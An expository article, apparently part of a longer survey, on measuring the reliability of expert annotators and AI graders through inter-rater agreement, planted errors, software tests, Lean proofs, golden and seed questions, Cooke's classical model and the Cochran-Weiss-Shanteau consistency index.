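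A grader's agreement with physicians is much weaker evidence that its marks are right. When two physicians split on a case, any mark agrees with exactly one of them, so the case can't show whether the grader is right. With 22.5% of cases disputed, even a grader that matched every unanimous decision would agree with individual physicians only about 89% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest reporting disputed and undisputed cases separately, which would at least keep the disputed cases from obscuring how the grader does on the others.

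An automated grader can agree with physicians more than they agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model on physicians' marks, and it reached a macro-F1 of 0.844 with one group of physicians and 0.808 with a second, compared with 0.772 between the groups. Such a grader may have learned to ignore individual physicians' slips, but it may also have learned the mistakes they share. For example, if physicians giving yes-or-no marks all make the same mistake on 10 cases in 100, and each is independently right 90% of the time on the other 90, two physicians will agree on about 84 cases on average. A grader that learned the shared mistake but ignored the individual slips would agree with each physician on about 91 cases, and would still be wrong on 10.

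| Grader | Right marks | Agreement with a physician |
|---|---|---|
| Another physician | 81% | 84% |
| Perfect grader | 100% | 81% |
| Grader that makes only the shared mistakes | 90% | 91% |

Choosing a grader by agreement would favour one that repeats the mistakes over one that makes none, as happens with a faulty answer key. If a laboratory then used that grader's scores as a training reward, as Zhang and colleagues did with RubricsTree, the model would learn the mistakes too.

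Overall agreement can also hide a difference in strictness. GPT-5.1, the main grader in ClinConsensus, had an average agreement of 0.759 with the two groups, close to the human level. But it marked only 36.9% of criteria "met", at least 14 percentage points below either group. Zheng and colleagues chose it partly because it was strict and hadn't been trained on their physicians' marks. That is reasonable for ranking models, but its scores would be misleading as estimates of how many criteria physicians would mark "met".

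*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI graders on five medical tasks. The best leading model agreed with physicians as much as they agreed with each other on three tasks, but fell short on two. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians 68% of the time, but GPT-5 did so only 30% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 28%, though all three used the same rubric. One good result for an AI grader is therefore little reason to trust it, or another model, on a different task.

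Buckley and colleagues then trained a smaller model, PrecepTron, on physicians' scores for between 2 and 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose on every task, by 4 to 15 points. They suggest that researchers could retrain it to imitate specialists instead of generalists and see whether a study's conclusions change. This would be a useful test, and it also shows that the grader learns the views of a particular panel. Buckley and colleagues suspect that PrecepTron was lenient in one borderline case because the physicians it learned from had been.

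The way researchers measure agreement can favour an automated grader. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, report a macro-F1 of 0.930 for their automated grader and an average of 0.904 for individual physicians. They compared the grader's marks with the majority vote of three physicians, but compared each physician's marks with those of the other two, with a fourth settling any disagreement between them. The grader also scored higher than the physicians at judging whether answers applied medical evidence correctly, where the physicians agreed least. Zhao and colleagues say this doesn't indicate an advantage for automated grading, because the right marks were ambiguous.

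Training the physicians can also raise agreement. For *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that deal with patients, eight clinicians did three practice rounds before grading. After each round, the researchers analysed where the clinicians and a panel of AI graders disagreed. This can clear up misunderstandings about the criteria, but it may also move the clinicians towards the AI panel, whose reliability their marks were supposed to test. If a few clinicians graded the same conversations without seeing or discussing the AI panel's marks, their grades would show how much of the agreement came from the practice rounds.

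Even a grader that matched physicians' marks perfectly would inherit any weakness in the rubric. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the opening of each case and had PrecepTron grade its answers. On four of five questions about managing a patient, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the available points after seeing about 40 words of the case. Buckley and colleagues suspect that the questions gave away key details and that the rubrics reward good guesses.

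## Planted errors, software tests and formal proofs as answer keys

When two of HealthBench's physicians disagree, nobody can look up which of them is right. But for some items, researchers can know the answer without mastering the subject. Someone who plants a mistake in an answer knows it is there, and a computer can test a program or check a formal proof. Experts can then be checked against a fact instead of the researchers' opinion, but that fact usually covers only part of what an expert has to judge.

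### How OpenAI planted bugs in code

CriticGPT was a model that OpenAI trained to point out problems in code, and the study behind it is a rare published look at a laboratory's own training data. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, took programming questions and model-written answers, mostly short pieces of Python, from the data used to train ChatGPT. The test had four steps:

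1. A contractor edits an answer to add a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The contractor checks that an AI critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. (OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this.)
3. Another contractor or an AI critic reviews the edited code and writes a critique.
4. Contractors compare four critiques without knowing who wrote them. With the bug's description in front of them, they rate from 1 to 7 whether each critique mentions it.

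The human reviewers came from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each item, and could run the code and consult manuals. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did. Contractors also preferred the models' critiques of this code to the reviewers' more than 80% of the time.

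McAleese and colleagues think the contractors missed bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, then because they lacked knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and lastly because the bugs were difficult. A tester who had never used the library could still have found that gap in a contractor's knowledge, because the bug's description states what a good reviewer should find.

The bug description also made grading more consistent. Contractors agreed with each other more about whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than about whether it was thorough or contained nitpicks. When they compared critiques of poorly rated code without a known bug, they often disagreed about which was better. But contractors were biased toward their own bug descriptions, usually rating them higher than independent graders did.

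### False alarms

A reviewer who objects to everything will catch every planted error. The AI critics tended to over-object, reporting more nonexistent bugs and making more nitpicks than people did. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors who started from an AI critic's draft wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and those who started from CriticGPT's draft reported fewer false problems than CriticGPT did by itself.

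To measure false alarms, a tester also needs answers without planted errors. But an untouched answer may contain a natural error, so an objection to it could be right. One way around this is to give reviewers a random mix of edited and untouched answers and compare how often they object to each. In this invented example, the first reviewer catches more planted errors but is worse at telling the two kinds of answer apart:

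| Reviewer | Objects to edited answers | Objects to untouched answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to most things | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| Selective | 70% | 10% | 60 points |

Natural errors should be about equally common in both groups of answers, so they can't explain the difference. The tester still doesn't know how many of the objections to untouched answers were justified.

### Planted and natural bugs

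McAleese and colleagues also used answers in which an annotator had already found a clear problem. These natural bugs were less severe on average than the planted ones and easier for people to spot, as expected given that someone had already found them. Neither set contained natural bugs that nobody had noticed, which are the ones a laboratory most needs its experts to find.

In another experiment, OpenAI ran CriticGPT on many ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless", most of which weren't about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they decided the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

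The two percentages aren't directly comparable. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and the critique may have led some contractors to see a problem that wasn't there. But the critic directed contractors to errors that an ordinary second reviewer would probably have missed.

Planted errors can also lead a reviewer to neglect other types of error. OpenAI trained CriticGPT mostly on planted bugs, and one version learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. A physician who noticed that the planted errors were always wrong doses might start checking doses carefully and skim the rest.

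The difference between planted and natural errors also matters when a laboratory wants to know how many errors remain in its data. Suppose reviewers find 60 of 100 planted errors and 30 natural ones. If natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 50 of them and 20 remain. If reviewers find only 30% of natural errors, there were 100 and 70 remain, even though the results for the planted errors are the same.

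The First Proof project gives AI systems research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems' proofs tended to spell out routine steps and gloss over the hardest ones. Some proofs attributed a key step to "standard arguments", or cited papers that didn't contain the result. A realistic planted error would therefore remove the argument for a hard step or add a false citation, rather than change a plus sign to a minus. A tester could swap a citation without knowing much mathematics, but would need an expert to identify the hardest step.

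### Step-by-step labels in PRM800K

An earlier OpenAI project, described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), used known final answers for part of the checking. People labeled the individual steps of model-written solutions to problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. They marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

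Software compared each solution's final answer with the known one. The researchers then mostly gave labelers wrong solutions that their reward model had rated highly. Each contained at least one mistake that the reward model had missed and nobody had yet located. One solution, for example, wrote 200,000 as 2⁹ × 5⁴, which equals 320,000. For most of the project, labelers stopped at the first step they labeled negative.

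A labeler who approves every step of a solution that ends in a wrong answer has missed an error. This check needs no expert, but it is weak here because labelers could see the correct final answer. They knew when to expect a mistake and could pass the check by marking any step as wrong, even a correct one.

OpenAI screened candidate labelers against its researchers' own judgment. The researchers took 30 solutions and marked which steps a labeler could reasonably call incorrect. Candidates had to agree with these gold labels at least 75% of the time, the same cutoff OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. If each solution counted once, a candidate who agreed with the researchers 90% of the time in the long run would pass about 99% of the time, and one who agreed 60% of the time would pass about 4% of the time. The test was therefore long enough to separate good candidates from weak ones, provided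 the researchers' labels were correct.

The researchers kept checking labelers after hiring them. In each of ten rounds, they mixed 10 to 20 problems with gold labels into the ordinary work. They removed labelers whose results slipped too far and used common mistakes to prepare teaching material. The answer key was probably good, because people who build mathematical models can usually follow solutions at this level, though not research proofs.

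A correct final answer is weaker evidence about the quality of a solution than a wrong one, because a model can reach it by bad reasoning. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, took problems with known answers and had people check the full solutions. When a solution needed a valid proof as well as a correct answer to count, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

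Later projects found ways to label steps without people. In the method described in *MM-PRM* (2025), a model continues many times from the same step, and software counts how often it reaches the known answer. This is much cheaper than human labeling, but a model may recover from a false step, and that step would then get a good label. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that some recent work uses formal verification tools instead.

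### Golden questions for preference data

The quality checks in PRM800K are an example of golden questions, items with gold labels that a company mixes into ordinary work. (Seed questions are similar, but their answers may become known only later.) In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied which items to choose for preference data. They recommend questions that closely resemble the rest of the work and have highly certain answers. A careful annotator may look careless if the answer is uncertain, and an annotator who can spot the question can concentrate on it and rush everything else.

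Both recommendations come from a model of a company and an annotator. The company pays a bonus if the annotator's results on *n* golden questions pass a test, and the annotator decides how hard to work. If effort were fixed, a longer test would quickly become almost free of error. But annotators who know that the test is accurate can save effort by aiming just above the cutoff. With the best bonus scheme that still produces the effort the company wants, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to:

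1 / √(*n* log *n*)

Going from 25 golden questions to 100 would therefore cut the variance by a factor of only about 2.4.

Liu and colleagues then recruited 90 people online to choose the safer of two AI answers. Each person judged nine pairs, two of which were golden questions, and could earn a £0.50 bonus for getting both right. Half the participants saw golden questions that looked like the others, while the rest saw the same questions with an instruction such as "Please select Response 1".

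| Golden questions | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed both | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemble ordinary ones | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contain an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7 points |

The gap was larger for the questions that resembled ordinary ones, as the theory suggests. But each half had only 45 people, with seven other pairs per person, so the difference between the gaps could easily be luck. The recommendations seem sensible mainly because the reasoning behind them is sound.

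In expert work, questions with certain answers are hard to find. Liu and colleagues select them with a reward model, choosing the pairs of answers where the model is most confident about which one people prefer. On most of the datasets they tested, the model's prediction matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most confident about. This method works for detecting inattention, but it selects questions the reward model already gets right, and a laboratory doesn't need a chemist for those.

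Textbook questions also have answers that are known for certain, but they don't resemble the rest of the work. A chemist who has spent all morning on disputed reaction mechanisms would probably notice a question from a first-year course, and answering it correctly would be weak evidence of good judgment on the disputed mechanisms.

Answering enough golden questions could also take experts a long time. Liu and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and a hundred. OpenAI's code reviewers needed 50 minutes per item, and at that rate 50 questions would take each expert about 42 hours.

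Planted errors fit the two recommendations better, because an edited answer starts as an ordinary one and the editor knows what changed. OpenAI trained models to distinguish edited code from other code, to check that the edits were hard to detect. Small models struggled, though larger ones did better. The editor still has to know that the change is a mistake, since replacing "greater than" with "at least" might invalidate one proof but not another.

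### What software tests settle

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and checks the outputs, so a researcher who can't read code can use the results as gold labels. McAleese and colleagues collected pairs of model-written solutions to difficult programming-contest problems, in which one solution passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the passing one, without running any code.

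This is close to an ideal accuracy test for preference data, because the contractors made an ordinary comparison and the label didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and an early AI critic didn't help them significantly. The tests still identified the passing solution when experienced programmers struggled to.

Software tests can catch errors only in the cases they include. In one of the study's examples, ChatGPT wrote a function that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's path started with those characters, so it would also open a file in "/safedir-old", as CriticGPT pointed out. A test suite that requested one file from "/safedir" and one from a folder with a completely different name would miss this error. A programmer who rejected the function would be right, even though it passed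 the tests.

Tests also don't measure whether other people can maintain the code. A program with misleading names and the same calculation copied into six places can pass every test and still take days to change safely. When both answers in a comparison pass, the tests can't show which is better, so the laboratory again depends on a programmer's judgment.

Automatic marking can also make an expert's mistake look authoritative. FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems that require only a final answer, not a proof. Its maintainer, Epoch AI, announced in 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) notes that, after a human review, Epoch AI revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42%.

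### What Lean settles

Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a tester who can't follow the argument can still know that the formal statement is true. OpenAI published ten mathematical results on 1 August 2026, most on problems that had been open for decades. According to *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026), every result came with a Lean proof.

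Somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. For example, Lean would accept a proof of any claim about whole numbers that are greater than 5 and less than 3, because there are no such numbers. In a research paper, the conflicting conditions might be in separate definitions, where they are harder to notice. Checking the statement and its definitions is usually much less work than checking the whole proof, but it takes someone who understands both Lean and the subject.

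The formal proof may also differ from the written one, so Lean could confirm a theorem even if the manuscript's argument for it had a gap. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found the arguments for the ten results, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then translated the results into Lean. The audit therefore treats the connection between the manuscript and the Lean version as a separate question to assess.

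A true result can have a faulty write-up. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI proof-checking system, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, all missed by OpenAI's internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. A laboratory that used "the theorem is true" as the gold label for "this write-up is correct" would have penalised a mathematician for finding any of these mistakes.

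Lean also doesn't check whether people can understand a proof. After an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, a group of mathematicians published a shorter version of the proof that they called "digested". First Proof scored correctness and exposition separately in its third batch of problems, in October 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that an AI system called ProofCouncil passed nine of the ten problems on correctness but received full marks for exposition on only four.

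### How often experts agree about AI-written proofs

Most AI-written proofs that people read are in ordinary mathematical language, which Lean can't check directly, so laboratories and benchmark makers still need experts to grade them. In First Proof's informal first batch, the organisers found some AI solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*. For the second batch, they recruited 30 specialists and assigned two or three to each of 39 solutions, without revealing which AI system had written each one.

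The referees had to separate minor errors from major ones, and some asked where the boundary was. Abouzaid and colleagues told them to call an error minor if they were confident that a competent mathematician could fix it and wouldn't need to review the correction. The contributors' own solutions to the problems didn't work as answer keys. On one problem, an AI system impressed the referees by finding a correct proof that took a different route.

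Agreement can be high when graders give only a yes-or-no verdict. For the Open Proof Corpus, 13 judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it graded 5,062 AI-written proofs, mostly of school-level competition problems. Two judges independently graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. If every judge is wrong with probability *p* and mistakes are independent, then:

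0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*²

If two judges agree on 90.4% of proofs and make mistakes independently and equally often, each has an error rate of about 5%. But both judges can overlook the same subtle error. If they did so in 4% of proofs and made independent mistakes on the rest, the same level of agreement would correspond to an error rate of about 9% per judge.

Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so clearer instructions couldn't have prevented them. This is a reason not to settle such disputes by majority vote, since a judge who finds a false step in a proof is right even if two others approved it.

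Graders agree less often when they award points than when they only judge whether a proof is correct. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two experts gave the same number of points to only 32.3% of 65 answers, even though the material was easier than olympiad problems.

Some grading procedures make agreement between graders less informative. The graders in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) worked in the same room, could read an AI-generated judgment and discussed their disagreements. This may well have improved the final marks, but it means their agreement isn't independent evidence. *QEDBENCH* (2026) gave each problem to two independent experts where possible, matched experts to problems by the fields they had published in, and had a third expert resolve disagreements.

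Experts can also check an AI grader, but a perfect record may be based on few cases. In *QED* (2026), an AI verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and specialists accepted all 17. If specialists would reject 16% of the proofs the verifier accepts, they would still accept 17 in a row about 5% of the time. The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

Several people graded the answers to 43 questions in *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level problems. They agreed 93.7% of the time about whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time about whether the answer contained incorrect logic. Some of the disagreement arose because second graders rejected a solution without knowing that a theorem it cited existed and applied. The first graders knew their own questions better, so a laboratory that used the second graders to audit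 them would have given the better experts lower scores. It could have avoided this by asking for the reason behind each rejection and looking up the theorem.

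## Scoring experts by seed questions and by their own consistency

Planted errors and software tests establish the right answer for particular items. A laboratory could also ask an expert separate questions from the same field, whose answers it knows or will soon learn, and use the results to decide how far to trust the expert's other answers. Risk analysts have done this for decades with specialists in nuclear safety, volcanoes and food poisoning. When nobody knows the answers, a tester can still check whether an expert judges the same case the same way twice.

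### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. It is meant for quantities that nobody can measure in time for a decision, such as how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea. For each quantity, an expert states the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which are the values that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

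Some of the questions are seed questions, whose true answers the analyst has or will get. The expert's results on them produce two scores.

Statistical accuracy measures how well the expert's stated chances match what happened. (Older papers call it "calibration", in the forecasters' sense.) Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, calculate it from this statistic:

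T = 2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

M is the number of seed questions, and s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true values that fell in each range. T is zero when the shares match the expected ones and grows as they diverge. Statistical accuracy is the probability that an expert with correct quantiles would get a T at least this large by chance. Analysts approximate this probability using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

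Suppose two experts answer 20 seed questions:

| Expert | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | T | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20.4 | 0.0001 |

For B, T is 40 × [0.5 × ln(0.25/0.05) + 0.5 × ln(0.25/0.45)]. B was 90% sure that each true value lay between the outer quantiles, but half of the true values fell outside that range.

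An expert could avoid B's problem by giving enormously wide ranges, so the model also scores informativeness. For one question it is:

I = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

Here r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the plausible scale that each range covers. On a scale from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and the narrower 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. The expert's informativeness is their average score over all seed questions.

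An expert's weight is proportional to their statistical accuracy times their informativeness, and experts below a chosen cutoff for statistical accuracy get no weight. If A scored 0.55 for informativeness and B scored 1.15, their products would be 0.55 and about 0.00016. Even without a cutoff, A would get more than 99.9% of the weight. Narrow ranges therefore help an expert only when the experts have similar statistical accuracy.

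Most experts studied score poorly for statistical accuracy. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in studies from before 2006 scored below 0.05. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) found that about three-quarters of 530 experts in later studies would fail at the same level.

The score is crude when there are few questions. With ten, nobody can score above 0.83, because a perfect score would require 5% of the true values, or half of one, to fall below the 5% quantile. Hanea and Nane give an example of two experts who both have one true value in each outer range. For the first expert, the other eight values fall evenly on either side of the median, which gives a score of 0.83. The second has the same ranges but guesses four values exactly. The formula counts an exact hit as falling below the median, so this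 expert scores 0.39. A best guess doesn't earn a higher score for being close to the truth, or even equal to it.

### Choosing seed questions

The best seed questions ask for predictions in the experts' own field. Hanea and Nane describe asking about childhood vaccination rates in Europe a month before the only report containing them is due. Seed questions can also come from confidential reports. When no suitable data exist, analysts use questions about neighbouring subjects. One study concerned a parasite that had only recently infected a species of oyster, so its seed questions covered the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species.

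Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions, in exactly the same format as the real ones. To support matching the format, they cite two studies in which experts who were good at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. The seed questions should also require judgment, since experts could score well on a memory test by knowing facts.

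Writing seed questions also takes expertise. Cooke and colleagues say it requires studying the subject in depth and is much easier with a specialist on the team. That specialist can't serve on the panel. A laboratory that can't judge chemistry would still need a chemist it trusts, but only to find questions that an experiment will answer.

### Lasting differences between experts

Weighting makes sense only if some experts are really better than others. To test this, Cooke and colleagues took 49 panels and shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's members, 1,000 times per panel. If some experts are consistently worse, shuffling spreads their poor answers over everyone, which lowers the average score because a few bad misses can ruin a member's score. If the experts differed only by luck, the real panels would have higher average statistical accuracy than the typical shuffled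 panel about half the time. They had higher accuracy in 42 of the 49 cases. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck may still be enough to explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

Shuffling can't distinguish a lack of skill from tiredness that lasts all day, because either may make someone do badly on every question. Their conclusion that random influences such as fatigue can't account for the differences is therefore slightly too strong. Testing the same people again on another day would distinguish tiredness from a lack of skill.

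Nane and Cooke (2024) report a seemingly contrary result in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*. They recorded where each true value fell in each expert's distribution, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in these positions, and differences between experts explained less than 2%.

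But an expert's average position shows only whether they tend to guess too high or too low. B's misses fall equally on both sides, so B, like A, would average about 0.5. The small share for physicians in HealthBench had a similar limitation, because it measured leniency and not accuracy.

The large share for questions is a sign that the experts' errors were correlated. On two of the 16 questions, the true value fell on average at about the 94th percentile of the experts' distributions, so nearly all of them had guessed too low. Reweighting the experts can't do much to correct an error that almost all of them make.

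### The dispute over out-of-sample tests

A weighting scheme will usually look good on the questions used to set its weights, so Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If each method were equally likely to win a study, performance weights would do at least that well 21% of the time.

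In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) checked half of Clemen's results and confirmed them, but preferred another test. In 13 studies with enough seed questions, Cooke set the weights on one half and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Coin flips would produce 20 or more wins about 0.5% of the time. Cooke gives 0.12%, which is the chance of 21 or more. The evidence is a little weaker than either figure suggests, since each study counts twice.

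Cooke argues that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights, because it favours the experts who did badly on the missing question. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, illustrate this with a coin that lands heads five times and tails five times. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%. Both fit the ten tosses equally well, so they get equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If one tail is removed, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight. The combined forecast then gives tails only a 32% chance, although the toss to be predicted is a tail. Removing a head produces the same error in reverse.

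The example depends on the tosses being perfectly balanced. In a lopsided set, removing a toss of the more common kind usually leaves the weights favoring the correct outcome. For scores that are sums over questions, these effects cancel out across many random sets. Statistical accuracy isn't such a sum, so the bias may be real, but the coin example doesn't prove it.

Later tests used about 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to check them, repeating this for every possible split of that size. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies in Colson and Cooke's analysis, and in 42 of 49 in the update by Cooke and colleagues. In a study labelled "San Diego", however, equal weights did better no matter how many questions the analysts used to set the performance weights.

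Performance weights also beat equal weights mainly because their ranges were narrower. In the update, their statistical accuracy averaged 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. Someone planning sea defences may gladly accept lower statistical accuracy in exchange for narrower ranges, but that trade is less attractive to a laboratory that wants to know which expert is right.

Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, set weights with one measure of statistical accuracy and evaluated them with others. Performance weights did better on four of the five measures. This answers the complaint that the same rule both sets and evaluates the weights, but using a different measure does not replace testing on new questions. Cooke is also an author of all these favourable studies. The scheme probably helps on typical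 panels, though more tests by people with no stake in it would be welcome.

Weighting experts by performance seems to make the combined estimate only modestly more accurate. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of turning a panel's answers into one estimate, apparently using the same questions that set the weights. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 65% larger than the median of the performance-weighted distribution, and 46% larger than the median of the equally weighted one. Performance weighting therefore reduced the error by only about 12% compared with equal weighting (1 − 1.46/1.65). Most of the improvement over averaging medians came from asking experts for ranges and combining those into one distribution.

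### Seed questions for preference annotators

All these studies scored estimates of quantities, so applying the method to people who compare AI answers is an extrapolation and would need several changes.

A preference is a choice between two answers, so it has no quantiles. The classical model has a version for yes-or-no questions, but Hanea and Nane note that analysts rarely use it and that it needs many more seed questions. The laboratory could count correct choices instead, but that also takes many questions. If one expert is right 90% of the time and another 80%, the weaker expert would equal or beat the stronger one about 30% of the time on 15 seed comparisons, and about 3% of the time on 100.

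Counting correct choices also rewards a skill other than calibration. Cooke's reply to Clemen describes two forecasters who give the chance of rain on 1,000 days, using figures from 5% to 95% equally often. For the first, it rains on 5% of the "5%" days, 15% of the "15%" days and so on. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second forecaster does better on a standard score for individual forecasts, which Cooke treats as a flaw in the score because that forecaster's percentages are badly wrong.

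But anyone who only wants to know whether to take an umbrella should hire the second forecaster, who is on the right side of 50% every day, compared with 75% of the time for the first. A laboratory collecting simple preferences is in the same position. It needs accurate percentages only if it asks annotators how sure they are and uses the answers, for example to give doubtful comparisons less weight in training. Nane and Cooke also found that experts with good statistical accuracy were only slightly more likely to have best guesses near the truth.

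Like golden questions, the seed comparisons should look like ordinary work, and nobody should be able to look up their answers. A laboratory might buy unpublished results from a chemistry group, then have a model write two explanations of what a reaction produces, one of which reaches the true result. Other chemists would choose the better explanation before the results are published. A chatbot couldn't find the answer for them, although it might predict it.

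The laboratory would still need to ask separately which result is correct and which explanation is better, since the right result can come with worse reasoning. Success on these questions would also be evidence mainly of skill at questions of the same kind. A physician who can predict a drug trial's outcome won't necessarily notice a wrong dose in the middle of a long answer.

### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

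The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a score that needs no answers. They reasoned that a good judge responds differently to different cases and similarly to the same case when it comes up again. Their index divides the one by the other:

index = variation between cases / variation between repeats

With *n* cases, each graded *r* times:

variation between cases = *r* × sum of (case average − overall average)² / (*n* − 1)

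variation between repeats = sum of (grade − case average)² / (*n* × (*r* − 1))

This is the F-ratio from the analysis of variance. The statistician William Cochran had independently suggested using it to compare measuring instruments, so the index is also named after him.

Suppose three mathematicians each grade four proofs twice, scoring them out of 10. The proofs deserve 2, 4, 6 and 8, but the tester doesn't know that.

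| Judge | Deserves 2 | Deserves 4 | Deserves 6 | Deserves 8 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 6, 5 | 8, 7 | 17.3 |
| Erratic | 2, 6 | 7, 3 | 4, 8 | 9, 5 | 0.4 |
| Rewards length | 8, 7 | 6, 5 | 4, 5 | 2, 3 | 17.3 |

The careful judge's averages for the four proofs are 2.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 7.5, and the overall average is 5. The variation between cases is 2 × (6.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 6.25) / 3 = 8.67. Every grade is half a point from its proof's average, so the variation between repeats is 8 × 0.25 / 4 = 0.5. Dividing the first variation by the second gives 17.3.

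In this example the worst proofs are the longest, so the judge who rewards length ranks them in reverse order. That judge still gets the same score, because the grades separate the proofs just as clearly and are just as consistent when the judge grades the same proof again. Weiss and Shanteau regard a high index as necessary but not sufficient for good judgment, and warn that a judge who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature can also score high.

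### Arithmetic and golf

*Criteria for performance evaluation* (2009) tested the index on tasks with known answers. Twenty students added and multiplied pairs of numbers in their heads under time pressure. They did 64 problems at each of three levels of difficulty for both operations, and did every problem twice. The researchers ranked the students by the index and by their average error. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.46, or 0.50 without one student whose index was far above everyone else's.

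Twelve experienced golfers then putted at a target from nine starting points, in two rounds of 21 putts. The researchers calculated the index from how far the ball rolled, without using the distance to the target or the direction of the putt. The index's ranking of the golfers had a correlation of 0.68 with their actual accuracy. With so few golfers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

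In the golf experiment, a simpler method did better. Ranking the players by how close they came to the group's average distance gave a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy. This is expected when everyone can see the target and nobody has been taught to aim elsewhere. Neither experiment included a common misconception, so we can't tell from them how often experts give consistent but wrong answers.

The index may be more useful for following one person over time. The paper describes an earlier study of simulated air traffic control in which the index kept rising with training after the number of accidents had stopped falling. A laboratory could similarly use it to notice when a reliable annotator has become tired or careless.

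### Disguised repeats

Using repeated cases to screen preference annotators is again an inference from other kinds of work. Repeats could distinguish an annotator's fixed habits from momentary slips, which HealthBench's data can't do, but only if the annotator doesn't recognise the cases. Someone who spent 50 minutes reviewing a program will probably remember it the next day and may repeat the earlier verdict from memory.

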